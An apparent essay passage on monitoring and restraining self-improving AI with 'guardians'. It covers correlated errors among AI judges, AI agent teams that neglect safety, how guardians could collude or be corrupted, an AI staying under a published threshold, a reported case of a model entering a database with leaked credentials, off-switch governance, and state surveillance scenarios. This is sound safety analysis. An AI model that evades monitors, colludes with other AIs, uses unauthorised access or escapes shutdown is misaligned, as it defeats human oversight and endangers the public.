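They also simulated a job market that closely resembles a team of weak guardians. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of the applicants to interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some applicants really did suit the job badly, so the gap overstates the effect of shared mistakes.

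Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges can be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. These were questions on which people disagree as well, but human annotators were more independent, worth 5.8 votes on the same measure.

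The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may explain some of the rest.

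All these studies tested general language models, which learn from much the same text. The results apply directly to most of today's monitors but only loosely to narrow guardians. A chip counter and a network monitor share no training text and measure different things, so they could be far more independent than nine language models. They could still fail together if they read the same log or if the same engineers overlooked the same danger. A company could estimate how often its guardians fail together by staging dangerous events and recording which guardians missed each one, but it could stage only the dangers it had thought of.

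### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

A group can also miss a danger that any one of its members would have dealt with alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the best-known example is that bystanders are less likely to help when other people are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same effect occurs in teams of AI agents.

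One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To meet the safety target, the program had to send at least 27 of them for treatment at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost was $1,445, so the builders had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

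The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each coder responsible for one part of the program. Every agent in a team used the same model. They tested five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about thirty times per model.

The teams usually put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of AIs will behave from the model's capability or from a team's results on a different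 task.

The records of the sepsis runs suggest a reason. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, so they were less likely to find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix the problem. Some agents left it to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing.

Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so neither figure is proof that the behaviours caused the gap.

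Srinivasan and colleagues tried some obvious remedies, such as having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program's safety, but these did not work reliably. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. On average across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15. A single agent was 24 points ahead of the ordinary team.

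These agents were building a program, not guarding one. A chip counter can't leave its work to another guardian, but the people who design and maintain the guardians can leave work to each other. If four groups of engineers each own one detector, each group may assume that a doubtful case belongs to another, and nobody may test the whole arrangement against a realistic escape. The study suggests putting one person or one AI in charge of the whole arrangement, with authority over every part. An AI in that position would have to understand all the domains, so it could not be narrow.

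### Whether guardians could collude

General AIs acting as guardians might also help the subject hide a danger, which is worse than overlooking it. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can easily prevent such collusion, even among superintelligent systems.

On this account, collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that deal with one another repeatedly, can see one another's moves and all know that these conditions hold. It is hardest among many AIs with different histories, goals and information, especially if a single defector can expose the plot. Designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second arrangement, since they get better answers when several systems compete to propose them and varied critics look for faults. They can also give each system only the information its task requires and run it as a fixed copy with no memory of earlier problems,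 so that it has no record of past favours to return. Under these conditions, adding AIs can improve safety even if none of them is trustworthy.

Suppose each of twenty critics has a 90 per cent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty join is only 12 per cent. Like the same calculation for twenty guardians, this depends on the assumption of independence, and twenty copies of one model would probably all join or all refuse.

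Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to collude once they are clever enough to matter. Their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers people using untrustworthy AIs to help build a superintelligence that serves humanity. Once it was built, those AIs would never get another chance to take the universe's resources for themselves, so they would look hardest for ways to cooperate with each other just as the work neared completion. They add that today's models can already send each other secret messages, even when developers have trained them separately. Another part of the supplement, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, suggests that several AIs might jointly build a successor to represent their combined goals. They might then not have to trust one another to share the gains later.

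The two sides partly have different arrangements in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs that have lasting goals, understand their situation and can communicate, and Drexler wants designers to restrict all three. A large prize doesn't help an AI without memory or contacts work out which others would join it, and a single informer could ruin the plan. Drexler adds that a superintelligence able to infer that other AIs existed would also infer that some were unlike itself, which would make collusion risky. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most selfish AI.

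Drexler's argument is less convincing for guardians than for the question-answering systems it was written about. A guardian that watches one project for months deals with the same subject every day and may need a memory. The evidence on shared errors also makes it harder to assume that AIs from different companies are diverse, although models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals.

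Narrow guardians such as the chip counter can't collude, because they have no goals, but a subject could achieve the same result by corrupting them all. If the subject helped write the updates for all four detectors in the research cluster, it could put the same flaw in each, and they would all report "normal" at the critical moment. Having different people write each detector's updates would protect against this better than adding detectors updated by the same source.

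### Sub-critical alone, super-critical together

Two sub-critical pieces of uranium can explode when brought together. In a small piece, many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split an atom. With a second piece alongside, some of those neutrons split atoms there. The Hiroshima bomb worked by firing one sub-critical piece of uranium into another.

AI systems can combine in a similar way if improvements to one of them help to improve the others. Suppose there are n similar systems. Let a be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to in the same system, and b the number it leads to in each of the others. The multiplication factor for the whole group is then

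k = a + (n − 1)b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.03, each system on its own is far below the threshold of 1, and its effect on any other system is tiny. Seventeen systems together have a k of 0.98, which is still sub-critical. Adding one more raises k to 1.01, and the group's growth no longer dies out. If b is zero, k stays at 0.5 however many systems there are.

The comparison with uranium is too pessimistic in one respect. Neutrons travel between the pieces on their own, but an improvement reaches another AI only through a connection such as shared code, shared data or an engineer who copies a good idea. A company can cut many of these connections if it knows about them.

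Drexler expects AI to speed up its own development through many specialised services rather than through one AI that rewrites itself. In machine translation, for example, some systems design translation software, others train it, and the finished product translates. None of these systems modifies itself, but similar services could together produce better versions of every system involved, including those that do the designing and training. Drexler calls this kind of automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A guardian that watched each service for signs of self-improvement could miss this process completely, so it would have to measure the pace of progress across all the services.

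Narrow guardians can together form a general system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually, much as a company can do things no employee could do alone.

Guardians could become part of such a group. When a code auditor rejects a faulty change and explains the fault, as a good reviewer would, the subject's next attempt will probably be better. Twenty such auditors might speed up the research they were meant to restrain. A detector that can only report "normal" or "alarm", and cannot retrain itself, adds almost nothing to k. Engineers can easily hold a chip counter to those limits, but will find it harder with a code auditor because its explanations are useful to them too.

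## What guardians could do after an alarm, and who would control them

A detector that can only report "normal" or "alarm" is hard to misuse, but it can't stop the AI by itself. When it raises an alarm, a program, a switch or a person has to restrain the AI. How much harm a false alarm does depends partly on which restraint is used, and whoever controls the restraint can decide not to use it.

### Four ways to restrain a subject

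A company could slow the subject, withdraw its permissions, pause it or cut its power. The table compares these options for a research cluster like the one described earlier.

| Action | What it needs | Cost if the alarm is false | Human consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the process | Control of the software that shares out the chips | Some delay | Not needed in advance |
| Withdraw permissions | A full list of the passwords, keys and connections the subject can use | Work that depends on them stalls | Needed only to restore them |
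| Pause | Software that saves every job and then stops it | All work stops, but no results are lost | Needed only to restart |
| Cut the power | A physical switch that works without the cluster's software | All work stops, and anything unsaved is lost | Needed in advance, unless a pause has failed |

Giving the subject fewer chips or delaying each new version slows it down, which lets engineers watch what it does next. But this only lengthens each round of improvement. If k stays above 1, growth continues at a slower pace.

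Withdrawing permissions is more selective, because the company can cut the subject off from the network and let its other work continue. But the company can cancel only the access it granted. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 got into a database using leaked login details that Anthropic had never issued.

If each of the cluster's 10,000 chips costs $3 an hour, a needless pause wastes $30,000 an hour. A pause also relies on the cluster's own software, which the subject might have changed if it can edit code. A power switch avoids that problem, but if the cluster saves its work once an hour, a sudden cut destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $15,000. The guardians and their log need a separate power supply so that engineers can still see what is happening. None of the four actions would stop a copy of the subject that is already outside the building.

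Whether a stop should be automatic depends on how often the alarms are right, as well as on how fast the subject is improving. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping for nothing. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average if

pL > (1 − p)C

If only 1 per cent of alarms are real, a pause is worthwhile only when L is more than 99 times C. An hour's pause at $30,000 would have to prevent a loss of about $3 million, and the escape of a self-improving AI could cost far more than that. But a guardian that raised a thousand false alarms a day would keep the cluster permanently paused. A noisy detector should therefore trigger only mild restraints, such as holding back one new version, and the company should reserve full pauses for alarms that are rarely wrong.

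Stopping is not always safe either. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* mentions that drivers of cars with automatic emergency brakes complain of sudden stops that endanger other cars. Suddenly stopping an AI that runs a hospital's equipment could hurt patients, though a research cluster can stop at any moment without hurting anyone. A company that relies on automatic stops should keep the AI being guarded out of work that nobody can safely interrupt.

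### Trading halts in 2010 and 2015

Financial exchanges already use simple, fast guardians against a runaway process. Falling prices trigger some investors' standing orders to sell, and those sales push prices down further and trigger more orders. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

In *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that one trader's large automated sale had helped to start that day's fall in prices. The trader was selling the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2.45 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that the next orders could set off a cascade of falling prices, and it stopped trading in the E-mini for five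 seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price soon began to rise.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, later testified that the E-mini and the equivalent shares fell almost in step until the pause. The E-mini then stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME was defending its own product, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. But an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news was driving prices, presumably because sellers would still have a reason to sell when trading resumed.

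After the flash crash, regulators introduced halts for individual shares and funds. If a price stays at the edge of a permitted band for fifteen seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 these rules halted trading 1,278 times, and 257 securities were halted more than once, according to SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar's *Evolving Equity Markets Require Constant Attention* (October 2015).

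Prices still went badly wrong. InvestmentNews' *High-frequency traders offer three solutions to solve ETF trouble when volatility spikes* quotes a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that at 9.36 that morning one large fund, the iShares Core S&P 500, was trading about 20 per cent below its fair value and another about 30 per cent below. Each fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share itself. Traders normally keep its price in line with the basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning many of the shares had not yet started trading, so nobody knew exactly what the baskets were worth.

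Late openings can't be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, though all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time.

The halts may have made things worse. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed close to the price of the E-mini, while the third, the iShares fund, had two halts and strayed far from it. Between those halts, the gap between the fund's best buying and selling prices exceeded 250 times its usual size. This doesn't prove that the halts caused these problems, because the rules halt a security only when its trading is already going badly. But there is little sign that the new rules prevented bad trades. SEC economists found that exchanges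 cancelled as many clearly mistaken trades under them as under the simpler halts that these rules replaced.

A separate guardian covered the whole market and would have stopped all trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 per cent, but it never acted. The SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The fall was about 8 per cent when calculated from live prices. The rule worked as its designers intended, but it relied on an out-of-date number. A chip counter could fail the same way if the log it reads is a few minutes behind.

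Restarting trade was harder than stopping it. Aguilar called reopening after a halt a particularly acute problem, and suggested that few buyers appeared because trading programs may not be designed for such rare events. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a critic who thought five-minute halts were too short for prices to settle, so that trading in some securities stopped again almost at once. Trading in one fund stopped eleven times on August 24.

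These cases show that software can stop a fast process within seconds by watching one number, without understanding the cause. But the pause in 2010 could help because the main problem was a temporary shortage of buyers, who came back, whereas pausing an AI does not by itself repair it.

Exchanges also have more control over trading than guardians would have over a subject. Every E-mini trade goes through the exchange's own computers, whereas a subject might have a copy running elsewhere. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, but nobody can undo an AI's escape. Traders do look for ways to profit from the rules, but few want to disable the guardian altogether, as a subject might.

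### Plans made before the alarm

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask, "If you catch an AI cheating, what would you do then?" They say warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do with them.

One reply is that people can agree on a pause in advance. During a crash, an exchange's managers don't debate whether to halt trading, because the rule already exists. An AI company could likewise decide beforehand which alarms trigger which restraint, how long a pause must last, who has to approve a restart and what evidence they need. For the research cluster, the plan might require a pause of at least a week after two alarms. Engineers could restart the subject only after reproducing the problem in an isolated copy and showing that their repair removed it.

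This reply deals with half of the objection. An agreed plan settles whether to stop, the decision people are most likely to get wrong under pressure, but it doesn't provide a repair. The company could restore the last version from before the alarm, but that version might make the same discovery. If nobody can find a repair, the only safe instruction is to leave the subject switched off, and the company has to accept that possibility when it writes the plan.

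People may also fail to make a plan that they know they need. In November 2013 the American exchanges said publicly that back-up plans were important for the auctions that open and close each trading day. Twenty months later, in July 2015, a software fault stopped trading at one major exchange for several hours, and Aguilar complained that there were still no such plans. An ordinary breakdown is a much simpler problem to prepare for than a misaligned AI.

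A plan is also more reliable if the company can't change it alone, because a company that writes its own plan for AI can rewrite it on the day of the alarm. An exchange, for example, can't waive a trading halt to please a large customer, because the rule needs the regulator's approval.

### Whether developers would stop

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expect to find a technical solution, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

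Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. But neither company names a condition under which it would stop training altogether in the replies that Mills quotes.

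The employees' fears don't show what executives have done, and anonymous sources may not be typical of the staff. Much of the debate also concerns whether to release the models, which matters less for self-improvement because an unreleased model can still do AI research inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Stopping an AI is easier if it doesn't resist. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts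 code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft with growing industry concern about controlling future AI.

A rule like this applies to the models, but the company still has to decide when to shut them down. The rule also works only if training makes the models follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A company with guardians presumably isn't sure that its training worked, so its off switch shouldn't depend on the subject's cooperation. The rule would be most valuable if a copy escaped, since nobody could reach that copy's off switch.

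### Who guards the guardians

The Etzionis expected several groups to control guardians. Manufacturers and owners would install some, while courts and police would use others to find out who was responsible for an accident. People would have the "ultimate say" over both guardians and ordinary AI systems. The Etzionis wanted the people who build and use the systems to have this authority because the law would hold them responsible for the results.

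In an interview about AI in medical care from the R Street Institute's *Experts*, Etzioni admitted that the question of who guards the guardians had no easy answer, and called an off switch that people could easily find "the best we can hope for".

People with an off switch still need to know when to use it. Guardians are meant to help because people can't follow the subject closely enough to judge this for themselves, but people may find it just as hard to tell whether a guardian has failed. The people who control the switch may also want to misuse it. For example, a company that is falling behind its competitors has a reason to switch off the guardian and leave the subject running. Engineers can make this harder by designing the subject to stop whenever its guardians do. In the research cluster, a detector that stops reporting already counts as an alarm.

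Legal responsibility is a weaker safeguard here than it is for cars. A manufacturer can pay compensation for a crash and correct the fault in its other vehicles. If a self-improving AI escaped for good, there might be no court able to award damages or company able to pay them.

Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, proposed making the guardians' software and inputs public, so that "everyone watches the watcher". Publishing works well for a proof checker, because knowing the rules doesn't help anyone get a false proof accepted. It works less well for a pace detector, since a subject that knew the threshold could stay just below it. Publishing the software doesn't show that a company is running it, or that anyone responds to its alarms.

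An outside body could check both. A regulator might receive every alarm directly and hold one of two keys needed for a restart, with the company holding the other. The company then couldn't ignore an alarm in secret. But the regulator would gain the power to keep a company's AI switched off for political reasons, so the company would need a way to appeal to a court or some other independent body.

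### Rival states and global surveillance

Even perfect control of one AI project would not stop the others, just as pausing trading in the E-mini did not stop share prices from falling. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond by threatening to sabotage a rival's project if they see the rival trying to gain dominance through AI, using methods that range from hacking to missile strikes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would in effect act as a guardian of the other's AI, without the other's consent.

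The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough for this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. A breakthrough might also take effect before a rival's spies could confirm it. The spies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and governments might spread false information to make their progress look slower than it was.

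A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is pulling ahead and prepares to sabotage it, when China is planning a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

The inequality for pausing a cluster also applies to attacking a country, but C is now the harm from a possible war. If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the alarm has to be right more than half the time. An alarm that is right once in a hundred times can justify an hour's pause, but not a missile strike. But governments may not wait for better evidence. Arnold points out that a state expecting an attack has a reason to attack first, and that its rival knows this.

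Spying can increase the tension, because the access that lets a state monitor a rival's research also lets it steal the results. Shulman's treaty inspectors would reduce this problem, since a machine that can report only violations can't pass on much worth stealing. But both governments would have to agree to let the machines in and trust that nobody had tampered with them. The inspectors would also need to look at more than chips, or they would miss the kind of progress DeepSeek made.

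*Narrow AI Nanny*, by Alexey Turchin, who also led the earlier work on AI police, describes how a single state might impose guardians on the whole world without such an agreement. In this plan, a nuclear power, probably acting through its intelligence service, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all other states. It takes control of the world and sets up a global surveillance system to find unauthorised AI research. It then bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along some safe path.

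Turchin says this is the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not a recommendation, and concedes that it could be "both dangerous and immoral". A state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and Turchin expects any such advantage to last no more than a year. Success could produce a totalitarian world government with unlimited corruption, and people who resisted it might turn to catastrophic terrorism. Officials could use the system for private gain. Turchin also thinks a state attempting such a takeover would more likely be pursuing national or sectarian goals than trying to prevent a dangerous AI.

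The surveillance would harm people even if its operators were honest. Turchin's model for the AI police is predictive policing, as in New Orleans, where Palantir software helped identify potential criminals from their social network activity. Secret builders of dangerous AI would be very rare, so even an accurate system could put a hundred innocent researchers under suspicion for every guilty one. Those researchers could lose their careers or their freedom, whereas a false alarm in the research cluster wastes computing time.

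A world government would still have to control any more advanced AI it used, and if it refused to use such AI, it might fail to foresee new dangers. Turchin would prefer countries to form a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but considers this unlikely without a shock such as a dangerous pandemic or an approaching asteroid. Even the committee would need AI police to monitor research.

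Turchin still concludes that narrow AI used in this way could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. That conclusion depends on the paper's starting assumption that nobody can make a self-improving AI safe, and on Turchin's low estimate of the chances of cooperation between states. Someone who thinks the United States and China might accept even limited inspections has much less reason to risk a world war by acting without their consent.
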